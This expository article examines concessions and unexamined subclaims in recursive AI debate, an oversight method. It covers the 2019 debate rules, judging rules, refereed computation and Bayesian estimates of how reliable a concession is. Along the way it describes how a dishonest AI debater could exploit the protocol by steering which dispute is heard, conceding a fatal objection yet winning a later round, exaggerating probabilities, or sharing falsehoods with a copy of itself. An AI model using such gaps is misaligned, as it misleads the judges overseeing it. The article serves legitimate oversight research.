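# Concessions and stipulated subclaims in recursive AI debate

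## How recursive debate splits a claim, and what it leaves unexamined

Recursive debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI debaters take opposite sides of a claim before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The debaters support their positions with smaller statements, called subclaims. They then choose one subclaim they disagree on, argue only about that one, and split it again, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to decide. The debater who wins that last dispute wins the whole debate.

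The judge therefore reads very little of the argument. Much of the rest goes unread because one debater accepts what the other has said, which is called a concession. A stipulated subclaim is one that the rules treat as settled because both debaters accept it. Concessions save the judge work, but a stipulated subclaim can be false, and the verdict then depends on a false claim that nobody examined.

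### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They began with the ways a person can supervise a machine. For some tasks, such as labelling images, a person can show the machine what to do. Few people could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but anyone can recognise a good backflip. On harder tasks, even judging the result can fail, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken, and somebody would then have to point that out. In debate, two systems keep responding to each other until the judge knows enough to decide.

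In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers train the model by rewarding the winner over many debates, and afterwards they can ask it for its opening answer and skip the argument. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

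In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists all the merits of Alaska and Bali, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels confident, because a judge who was sure of Bali after Bob's first answer would not yet have considered the passport.

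The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters, played by a search algorithm, saw the whole image. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters revealed in turn. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from a debate between an honest player and a liar, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player's rate fell to 74.4%. Recursive debate constrains a dishonest debater similarly, because each debater has to write down all the subclaims of an argument before learning which one the opponent will attack.

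### Rounds, depth and arbitration

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people stood in for the AI systems and argued about physics puzzles. Free conversation was a poor format because the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject, and judges lost track of which points still stood. The researchers responded by making recursion part of the rules.

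Under those rules, each debater starts a round by giving an argument of two to four claims for their position. Each may then raise objections to the other's argument, and the debater who receives an objection either concedes or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, which makes the debate recursive. The depth is the number of further rounds the rules allow. When the depth reaches zero or no dispute is left, the debate goes to arbitration, where the judge decides who won the last round. The judge reads the earlier rounds mainly to understand what the words in the last round mean.

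Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, and the honest debater says there are four. The last dispute is over the numbers from 6 to 10, where the dishonest debater counts two primes and the honest debater counts one. A judge can check these five numbers in a few seconds and see that only 7 is prime.

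The dishonest total of nine also requires four primes between 10 and 20, and three up to 5. Both statements are true (11, 13, 17 and 19; 2, 3 and 5), but the judge did not check either of them. The judge didn't need to, because the honest debater could count and chose the half that contained the error. If the dishonest debater had claimed the extra prime was between 10 and 20, the honest debater would have had to challenge that half instead.

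The rule for combining answers in this example is addition. Such a rule, which everyone agrees on beforehand, is called an aggregator, and a common one requires every subclaim to be true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, also consider majority vote. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 papers do, but the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, and Bob has about one chance in four of finding one by picking a paper at random. If she says that 50 do, a single paper that fails to support the claim overturns it, and Bob may have to read all 50 to find that paper. The harm one false concession can do therefore depends on the aggregator.

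### One leaf out of ten thousand

The claim, its subclaims, their subclaims and so on form a tree. A path down from the original claim is a branch, and the statements at the bottom, which are small enough to judge directly, are the leaves. Li and colleagues note that if every claim splits into *q* subclaims and the debate goes down *d* levels, exploring the whole tree takes time proportional to *q* to the power *d*. With ten subclaims per claim and a depth of four, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 leaves, and a single debate takes the judge to one of them. Judging them all at one minute each would take a person about 167 hours.

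The table follows one such debate, counting only the argument under attack.

| Round | Subclaims written down | Followed | Passed over | Leaves that those passed over account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 900 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 4 | 36 | 9,999 |

The debaters write down 40 subclaims and pass over 36 of them. The judge does not reach 9,999 of the leaves, and the debaters never write down 9,990 of those. The early rounds matter most because conceding one subclaim settles a thousand leaves in the first round but only one in the last.

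*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical hypothetical case, in which one AI system submits a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns a wrong value. The submitter traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The submitter cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to find out which version is installed, and can leave the rest of the code unread.

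The saving can be even larger when the judge's task is purely mechanical. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect. In one of their constructions, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit. Bob then either accepts her whole computation or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, that gate's output and its two inputs. This takes log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. If Bob accepts, Alice wins without the judge checking any gate.

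### Why one branch might be enough

The case for trusting a single branch comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues show that a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time, and theorists believe it contains far more than the judge could solve alone. The argument assumes that whenever a claim is false, the opponent can find the subclaim where it goes wrong.

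The 2018 paper describes these results only as analogies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, argue that assuming unlimited computing power for both debaters is too strong. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that a winning strategy may exist that no one can find, and that most of the theory does not address how a model would learn one. Debaters may also face obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, even if both know that one exists. In all these cases, the honest debater may follow the wrong branch or accept a subclaim it should have challenged, and the judge will not notice.

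Elizabeth Barnes said in an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment research, that a judge can learn about the whole tree from one path down it, but that a debater's victory is evidence for its answer only if the opponent brought up all the relevant criticisms. The verdict therefore depends on subclaims outside that path, and the judge has to rely on how the debaters handled them.

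### Four ways to leave the branch

A subclaim can end up off the branch in four ways:

- a debater explicitly concedes it
- nobody challenges it
- a debater challenges it, but the debate follows another dispute
- the judge has already decided it, in an earlier round or an earlier debate.

A judge can hold a debater to an explicit concession. Irving and colleagues give an example from a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice nevertheless denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what any of these terms mean can still see that her denial conflicts with what she has accepted, and can give the win to Bob. That verdict depends on the three agreed premises, which the judge cannot check.

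An opponent's silence about a subclaim is harder to interpret. In another game from the 2018 paper, two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who cannot see it. Each may reveal one pixel, which the judge sees as it really is. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win. Irving and colleagues therefore treat his choice not to reveal it as an admission that she is telling the truth. This inference is good here because Bob can see the picture and would win by refuting her. It applies less well under OpenAI's 2019 rules, which limit all of a debater's objections in a round to a total of 250 characters. An opponent may leave a subclaim unchallenged because they checked it and found it sound, or because they had no room to mention it.

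When a debater challenges a subclaim but the debate pursues a different dispute, the judge knows that the two sides disagree about the subclaim but has not heard their arguments about it. The subclaim remains unsettled, yet whoever wins the selected dispute wins the whole debate. Barnes and colleagues had no fixed rule for choosing among challenged objections. To be conservative, they let the dishonest debater choose, so the disputes their judges did not hear could well be the ones the dishonest debater most wanted to avoid.

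Prior decisions come up mainly when the judge hears several debates about the same tree. Li and colleagues repeat their debate many times because an opponent who picks subclaims at random will often miss the false one. A later run can then reach a subclaim the judge has already ruled on. That ruling is better support than a debater's word, but if it came at the end of a further branch, it depends on unexamined subclaims of its own.

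Barnes and colleagues write that they are unsure how the judge should treat the absence of an objection, a conceded objection and a challenged one, and the question remains open. The problem is circular, because what the judge can infer from a concession depends on why debaters concede, and debaters decide whether to concede by predicting how the judge will interpret it.

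## The rules for conceding or challenging a subclaim

In the rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote at OpenAI in 2019, conceding is a formal move with a fixed place in the round. The researchers developed these rules by trial and error. Elizabeth Barnes told Filan (2021) that people played the debaters strategically, and that she then changed the rules to favour honesty and helpfulness. The researchers revised the 2019 rules during 2020.

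### One round, step by step

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then has four steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four claims. Together with the claim or objection they support, these may take up no more than 250 characters, or about 40 words.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They may raise as many as they like within another 250 characters.
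3. If the depth is above zero, each debater goes through the objections to their own argument and either concedes or challenges each one.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the depth falls by one. If nobody has challenged an objection, the judge decides the debate.

An objection may dispute a single claim or the step from the claims to the conclusion. The second kind of objection is needed because an argument can fail even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the dishonest debater in the primes debate argues for a total of nine from three claims: ten of the numbers from 1 to 20 are odd; of these, 9 and 15 are not prime; and 2 is also prime. The claims are all true, and 10 − 2 + 1 = 9. The honest debater has no false claim to attack, but can object that the conclusion doesn't follow because 1 is also odd and not prime.

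The debaters write simultaneously, and each must make their own case. These rules address problems in earlier debates, where a dishonest debater could break the question down misleadingly and then fill in the parts with true statements. If this was persuasive, the honest debater spent the debate attacking it and did worse than when presenting their own argument. Barnes and colleagues also worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that attacking and defending are not equally easy in competitive debating.

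A debater who concedes an objection accepts that it is right. Under Barnes and colleagues' short outline of the rules, the objection is then added to the conceding debater's argument, but their detailed rules leave this out. A debater who challenges an objection claims that it is wrong and accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.

Conceding lets an honest debater correct a slip without losing. One of the physics questions in the 2019 debates was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Suppose the honest debater argues that it stays the same, but carelessly includes the claim that air weighs nothing. The opponent objects that air does have weight. If the honest debater challenges this objection, they may lose the whole debate. If they concede it, their argument still works, because the air in the bubble weighs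 too little to matter.

### Accepting a subclaim and accepting an objection

A concession may mean accepting a subclaim in the opponent's argument or accepting an objection to one's own argument. The 2019 rules provide an explicit move only for accepting an objection. A debater accepts an opponent's subclaim by not objecting to it.

| | Accepting the opponent's subclaim | Accepting an objection to one's own argument |
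|---|---|---|
| What the debater does | Raises no objection | Concedes the objection explicitly |
| Which argument it affects | The opponent's, which stands as written | The debater's own, which now includes the objection |
| When it can happen | In any round | Only when the depth is above zero |
| What it settles | One of the opponent's supporting points | That the debater's own argument contains an error |
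| What it leaves open | Whether the opponent's conclusion is right | Whether the debater's own conclusion survives the error |

Conceding a subclaim and accepting an objection both help the opponent, but to different degrees. In the primes debate, the honest debater concedes that there are four primes between 10 and 20. This gives the dishonest debater four of the nine primes they need, but it doesn't harm the honest debater's case, because the number is correct and the dispute is about the numbers up to 10. Accepting an objection usually does more harm, since it removes or weakens something the debater was relying on. The amount of damage depends on the argument. The error about the weight of air did none, but an error in a sum changes the total.

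An explicit concession also shows agreement more clearly than a failure to object does. Under the 2019 rules, both debaters present an argument, so a debater can contradict an opponent's subclaim without objecting to it. Suppose the dishonest debater had claimed that there are five primes between 10 and 20, and the honest debater's own argument said four. The two would disagree even if the honest debater used all 250 characters of objections on something else. A judge who compared the two arguments would see the disagreement, but a judge who looked only at the objections would think the honest debater had accepted the number.

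### The primes debate, round by round

The table shows how these rules apply to the debate about prime numbers that Barnes and colleagues use as their example.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Subclaim in dispute | Subclaim left undisputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 primes from 11 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 3 primes up to 5 |
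| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is 1 | The judge decides | |

The last column is a reconstruction from the totals in the second column.

The debate moves to a second round because the dishonest debater challenges the objection that there are only four primes up to 10. Conceding it would have lost them the debate. Their argument would then have counted four primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20, which makes eight. With no other objection outstanding, the judge would have had to choose between a claim of nine, supported by an argument that adds up to eight, and an objection that the total is eight. Challenging gives the dishonest debater another round, but they must then defend a smaller claim that is easier to check.

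A mistaken concession by the honest debater would be just as damaging. The honest debater's argument presumably counts four primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. If the dishonest debater objects that there are five up to 10 and the honest debater concedes, the honest debater's total becomes nine, which supports the opponent. The judge has not counted the primes and has no reason to, because both debaters now give the same numbers.

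The second round also shows why a debater must be able to object to the structure of an argument. The phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the dishonest subclaim is true, because there are two such primes, 5 and 7. But 5 is then counted twice, because the three primes up to 5 are 2, 3 and 5. The honest debater first asks a saved copy of the opponent to define the phrase. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the subclaim false, so the honest debater disputes it. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted both subclaims and objected that they do not add up to five primes.

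### Who chooses the next dispute

When a round produces several challenged objections, the 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose which one to debate next. If honest debaters still win under that rule, they should also win when somebody else chooses. The rule would not work outside an experiment, because nobody would know in advance which debater is dishonest.

The dishonest debater can, however, choose only a dispute in which one debater has raised an objection and the other has challenged it. Suppose the honest debater raises two objections, and the dishonest debater concedes one and challenges the other. The dishonest debater then raises one objection, which the honest debater challenges. The dishonest debater can now choose between two disputes, one about each debater's argument, and will presumably choose the one they are more likely to win. They can't choose the conceded objection,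 however serious it is.

Under the rules as written, whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater could concede a fatal objection and still win a later round about something else. In the primes debate, the dishonest debater could concede that there are only four primes up to 10, which brings their own total down to eight. Suppose the honest debater has also made a mistake, such as listing 15 as a prime, and challenges an objection to it. The dishonest debater can choose that dispute, win it, and so win the debate even though their argument no longer supports nine. The judge may see the earlier concession, but reads earlier rounds mainly for context and has to decide the last one.

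The honest debater can avoid this by conceding the mistake. If both debaters concede everything, no dispute is left to recurse on, and the judge compares the two arguments with their corrections included. The gap therefore matters most when an honest debater makes a mistake without realising it.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano suggest another way to choose where the debate goes next. Both debaters could propose a next step, and one proposal would be picked at random. Over three rounds, a dishonest debater would then have a one-in-eight chance of making every choice. But a dishonest debater could keep proposing the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could assess. To prevent this, the researchers made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose a branch.

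### When there is nothing left to challenge

If the debaters concede every objection, or raise none, the judge immediately decides whether the claim together with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. Because this is a comparison, the judge can prefer an argument that contains a conceded error if the alternative is worse.

Debaters concede or challenge only when the depth is above zero, so if the debate ends because the depth has reached zero, nobody has replied to the objections in the final round. The opponent might have accepted such an objection or had a good answer. Barnes and colleagues therefore tell the judge to draw conclusions from concessions only when the debate has ended with the depth still above zero.

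The same debate can reach the judge in different forms depending on its depth limit. If the primes debate had a depth of zero, the judge would see a claim that there are nine primes, an objection that there are eight, two short arguments, and perhaps an objection that there are only four primes up to 10. The dishonest debater would not have to say whether they accepted that last objection. With a depth of one, they would have to concede it or defend their count of five in a further round.

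### From claims to subquestions

The rules became more elaborate in 2020. That August, Barnes called them "somewhat complicated" in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* and asked for volunteers to play the dishonest side. Judges had five minutes to decide the final round, whereas the 2019 target had allowed them up to ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes also wanted people to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months, so playing the honest side well evidently took practice, even for people who knew the right answer.

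Barnes and Christiano then changed what the debaters argue about. In the 2019 rules, a debater made claims and the opponent objected to them, but it is not always clear whether a claim counts as true. Their example is "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so people disagree about whether the sentence is false or fails to say anything. In the revised rules, the debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better. Each debater writes several subquestions and answers them, and the opponent may offer alternative answers.

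In the new format, the primes debate would start with the question of how many primes there are up to 20, which the dishonest debater answers with nine. They then split the question in two, answering that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater offers four as an alternative answer to the first subquestion and concedes the second answer by offering no alternative.

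A concession of this kind settles less than one under the 2019 rules, where accepting a claim means accepting that it is true. A debater who offers no alternative answer indicates only that they have nothing better to propose, or nothing they consider worth proposing. The unchallenged answer may be incomplete or slightly wrong and still be the best one available. Barnes and Christiano also describe no separate step in which a debater accepts an opponent's alternative answer, so a debate can end with two competing answers to a subquestion and no concession from either debater.

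If opponents could only offer alternative answers, they could not object that the subanswers fail to support the conclusion. The revised rules therefore add a question to every argument about which main answer the subanswers support. In the argument about odd numbers, the honest debater would accept all three answers and use this question to point out that the argument left out the number 1.

Barnes and Christiano also let debaters give probabilities, because even an honest expert may be unsure of an answer. This makes agreement a matter of degree. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. The difference looks too small to argue about. But if a conclusion requires 100 independent claims like this one to all be true, it has a 99% chance of being true on the dishonest debater's figures and only a 13% chance on the correct ones. An honest debater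 who accepted each figure would have conceded almost the entire dispute.

Probabilities also required a different scoring rule. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 98% of the time, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the outcome the higher probability, the debater who said 99.99% wins 98 times out of 100, and training will teach debaters to exaggerate. The revised rules instead score debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the exaggerating debater gains about 0.03 bits when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 bits when it is false. That is an average loss of about 0.12 bits per question, so the honest debater gains by correcting even a small exaggeration.

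The revised rules also require both debaters to answer each question assuming that the asker's earlier answers are correct. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true, so the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater is sure that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% would suggest a one in four chance that both are true. Under this rule, the honest debater can give A a probability of 50% and then, assuming A is true, give B a probability of zero, which avoids conceding A and B together.

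### Later protocols

More recent protocols give the opponent different choices. The logic-circuit debate in *Debate is efficient with your time* lets Bob explicitly concede, but only by accepting Alice's whole computation. Bob makes no argument of his own, so he cannot accept an objection to part of it.

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability instead of accepting or challenging it. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and must say whether it is too high or too low. In the 2019 rules, an argument stands if the opponent cannot find a flaw in it. Here Alice has to find the flaw in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither debater can find one. He can therefore resist an argument without knowing which part of it is false, by giving low probabilities to many of its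 subclaims. But a correct argument may also fail if its conclusion depends on small differences in those probabilities.

Li and colleagues also leave out the choice between conceding and challenging. Alice answers every subquestion, and she loses at once if her answers do not add up to the answer she is defending. Bob then checks how sensitive her argument is to errors, and she loses if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks one subquestion at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subquestion. The judge learns nothing from the subquestions Bob does not pick, because Bob skips them by chance and may have no opinion about them.

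Bob does not need to know where Alice's error is, but without knowing he has to repeat the debate many times, while a debater who knew could catch her in one. The permitted level of sensitivity, which Li and colleagues call ρ, determines his chance of picking a false answer. If Alice's answer is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of following an error down to the next level, and at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of following it through all *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and a depth of four, his guaranteed chance is only 1 in 256 per debate, and at that rate he would need about 1,180 debates to be 99% sure of catching her.

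## What a judge may infer when both debaters agree

By the end of a recursive debate, the judge has seen many subclaims that neither debater disputed. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If both debaters accept a claim, the judge may then take it to be true, because an honest debater would not have accepted a false one. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied, that debater loses.

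The assumption that at least one debater is honest makes the judge's work easier, because looking for evidence of a lie can be much simpler than weighing two whole arguments against each other, especially in a subject the judge doesn't understand. But an honest debater may agree to a false subclaim because they believe it. A judge who infers truth from agreement is therefore also assuming that the honest debater knows enough to recognise every false subclaim.

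### Why the assumption need not be true

Barnes and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee an honest debater, but argue that the assumption only has to make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a judge who follows it prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one 60% of the time. When two dishonest debaters meet, at least one of them wins 50% or less of their debates and would do better by becoming honest. Two dishonest debaters are therefore never a stable outcome, however the judge treats them. If they agree on a falsehood and the judge believes it, the verdict may be wrong, but honesty is still the best strategy.

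This argument is about where training should end, but debaters have to get there by small improvements. Barnes and colleagues worry that the judge may reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for lying less. Suppose a debater early in training makes five false claims per debate and then learns to make only four. If the opponent accepts every false claim, the judge takes them all as true before and after the change, so the debater may gain nothing by improving.

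A reader who commented on the writeup was more optimistic. If many debates end when one debater catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more will tend to be caught first, so lying less is an advantage. This advantage only applies to lies that the opponent challenges, so neither debater is penalized for a falsehood they both accept.

### A case where agreement is enough

In disputes about a long computation, a judge can safely treat what both sides agree on as true if at least one side is honest. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) considers a client with a weak computer who asks several servers to run a program. The client can always determine the correct answer if at least one server is honest.

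The method relies on a program running in steps. At each step, a fixed rule turns the state of the machine, meaning everything in its memory, into the next state. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the procedure for two servers. If they report the same final state, the referee accepts it. If they report different final states, they still agree on the starting state, so there must be a step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee finds such a step by repeatedly asking both servers for the state at the middle of the disputed stretch.

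Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. Alice is honest and reports 256. Bob reports 260.

| The referee asks for the number after | Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Where the dispute must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 256 | 260 | Steps 1 to 8 |
| 4 steps | 16 | 16 | Steps 5 to 8 |
| 6 steps | 64 | 65 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 5 steps | 32 | 32 | Step 6 |

The referee now doubles 32, gets 64 and rules for Alice. The referee doesn't need to check how either server got to 32. One of the two servers is honest and ran the program correctly, and both accept 32, so 32 is correct. The search may miss Bob's other errors, but one is enough to show that his answer is unreliable. Because each question halves the disputed stretch, a program of about a million steps needs only about 20 questions.

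Real states are too large to send, so the servers send hashes, which are short codes computed from the whole state. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) arranges the hashes in a tree, with each hash computed from the two below it. If the servers disagree about one hash, they must also disagree about at least one of the two below it, so the referee can always trace the disagreement to a single block of data. Recursive debate uses the same idea to trace a false claim to a false subclaim.

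*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training. The referee first finds the training step at which two servers diverged, then the single operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. Unlike in the doubling example, two honest servers can get different results, because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The researchers wrote software that enforces a single order, which made training and running a small language model about 60% slower on one type of chip.

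Arun and colleagues also describe what happens when every server is dishonest. If the servers all give different answers, the referee can still expose all but one, but then accepts the remaining server's wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, the referee sees no dispute and checks nothing. Even in this setting, agreement supports an answer only as far as the referee can assume that at least one server is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) likewise assumes that one of two competing systems is honest, but there a learner questions them to assess the quality of machine learning models.

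Agreement is weaker evidence in an ordinary argument than in these protocols. An honest server has computed every intermediate state, but an honest debater may never have checked the subclaim they are accepting. A matching hash also shows that both servers are referring to the same state, whereas two debaters can accept the same sentence and mean different things by it. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation whose states are too large to describe precisely to the judge. A loose description of the midpoint state may fit some states consistent with the first half and others consistent with the second, even if no state is consistent with both. The honest debater then knows that the computation is wrong but can't tell which half to challenge.

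### What silence means with a limited number of rounds

Barnes and colleagues also gave their judges a more cautious instruction for debates that end because every objection has been conceded. Judges were to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted a conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, and that no obvious objection to any other claim would have succeeded. The researchers were "pretty sure" that this was not the correct inference either, because debaters have their own reasons for conceding.

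In July 2020, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked *How should AI debate be judged?* Christiano replied with a rule that depends on how many rounds remain. If none remain, judges should make their best guess from what they have read. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, judges should assume that each debater could have defended each of their statements in a further N-round debate.

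Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of a list, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Each round of recursion halves the list in dispute. If a further debate could last two rounds, a dispute about eight numbers would come down to two, and the judge could settle it. A debater who noticed a wrong total for eight numbers could have challenged it and won, so their silence is some evidence that the total is correct. A dispute about sixteen numbers would come down to four, and the judge still couldn't tell who was right, so silence about that total is much weaker evidence.

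Christiano immediately weakened the rule, writing that it does not hold at the start of training and that even at the end the judge knows only that neither debater expects to win "by a significant expected margin" by debating the statement. A debater who thinks the judge would side with them 52% of the time might let the statement pass, so a subclaim may go unchallenged even when debating it further would be little better than a coin toss. He called it an open research question what a judge can infer from knowing that two answers can both survive a debate of a given length, and he hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions as debates got longer.

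In practice, the researchers told judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. A debater usually won if their arguments were simple enough to settle in the rounds available and the opposite of their opponent's claims would have seemed just as reasonable as the claims themselves. Christiano did not think a more precise rule was a priority.

Demski objected to telling the debaters how long the debate would be. In the last round, a debater can make an indefensible statement because the opponent has no chance to criticise it. In the round before that, a debater can make a statement that takes more than one reply to refute, and so on back through the debate. He also rejected the convention in school debating that an unrefuted statement counts as established and an unrefuted refutation counts as decisive, which rewards whoever gets the last word.

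Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance after every round. If that chance is one in five, a debater can always expect four more rounds on average, so every statement faces the same expected scrutiny. But this makes Christiano's rule harder to apply, because the judge no longer knows how many rounds a debater had in mind when they let a statement pass, and can only average over the possibilities.

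Christiano answered that the judge should give little weight to late statements. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no rounds left, the judge should not accept X unless Y, Z and the step to X are all self-evident. "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better conclusion than "definitely X". The judge's uncertainty about the last statements then carries over to everything that depends on them. This removes most of the advantage of speaking last, but it also means a short debate can't justify much confidence in anything the judge could not have checked alone.

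A formal model supports both of Demski's concerns. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe debates in which the debaters take turns revealing facts about the world, and the judge updates correctly on each one. The debater who speaks second always has at least a slight edge, because they can choose their fact after seeing the opponent's. If each debater can reveal as many facts as the question depends on, the judge reaches the truth, because the honest debater can reveal them all. With fewer rounds, the judge may be wrong.

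A judge can know that every agreed subclaim is true and still be unable to answer the question. Suppose that three coins lie under three cups, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Each debater truthfully reveals one coin and accepts what the other has shown. The third coin is still hidden, so the judge has only an even chance of being right.

### How likely a conceded subclaim is to be false

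Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a concession is worth. Let *q* be the chance that a subclaim is false before the judge learns how the opponent responds. Let *f* be the chance that the opponent challenges a false subclaim, and *t* the chance that they challenge a true one. If the opponent concedes, then

P(false given conceded) = *q*(1 − *f*) / [*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)]

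The numerator is the chance that the subclaim is false and the opponent accepts it. The denominator is the chance that the opponent accepts it, whether it is true or false.

The figures below are illustrative. Suppose that 20% of subclaims are false, and that the opponent challenges 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 subclaims, 200 are false, and the opponent concedes 20 of them. The other 800 are true, and the opponent concedes 720. Of the 740 conceded subclaims, 20 are false, or about 2.7%. The second column shows the result for an opponent who challenges only 30% of the false subclaims.

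| | *f* = 0.9 | *f* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| False subclaims conceded, out of 200 | 20 | 140 |
| True subclaims conceded, out of 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a conceded subclaim is false | 2.7% | 16% |
| Chance that at least one of ten is false | 24% | 83% |

Even with a good opponent, relying on one concession is much safer than relying on ten. If a conclusion depends on ten conceded subclaims, there is about a one in four chance that at least one is false. To bring this down to 5%, the opponent would have to challenge about 98% of false subclaims. If the opponent had conceded all 36 subclaims passed over in the earlier example with 10,000 leaves, the chance that at least one was false would be about 63%, even with *f* at 0.9.

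These totals assume that the errors are independent. If one mistaken belief causes errors in several subclaims, those errors tend to occur together, and the chance of having at least one is usually lower. In the extreme case, where all ten subclaims are true or false together, that chance is 2.7%. But an argument that contains an error will then contain several, which is worse under an aggregator, such as majority vote, that can tolerate a single mistake.

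The instruction to treat agreed claims as true amounts to setting *f* to 1, so that the opponent never concedes a false subclaim. An honest server that has run the whole program meets this standard. If *f* equals *t*, the opponent challenges true and false subclaims equally often, so a concession gives the judge no information about whether the subclaim is true. When no rounds remain, for example, nobody can challenge anything, so *f* and *t* are both zero and the chance that a subclaim is false stays at 20%. Christiano's rule falls between these extremes, because *f* should be high for errors that the opponent could expose in the remaining rounds and low for other errors.

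### Two copies of the same model

The value of *f* depends on who the opponent is. In many versions of debate, both debaters are copies of one model. Barnes and colleagues argue from this that the honest debater can predict how the dishonest one will answer questions, because each knows everything the other knows. Shared knowledge also helps a debater spot deliberate lies, since if Alice writes a subclaim she knows is false, Bob knows it is false too.

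Bob is much less likely to catch an honest mistake than a lie. If Alice writes a false subclaim because she believes it, a copy of her probably believes it too. Suppose that half of the false subclaims are lies, of which Bob challenges 95%, and half are shared mistakes, of which he challenges 5%. Then he challenges only half of all false subclaims (*f* = 0.5). With the other numbers unchanged, about 12% of conceded subclaims are false, and almost all of these are shared mistakes.

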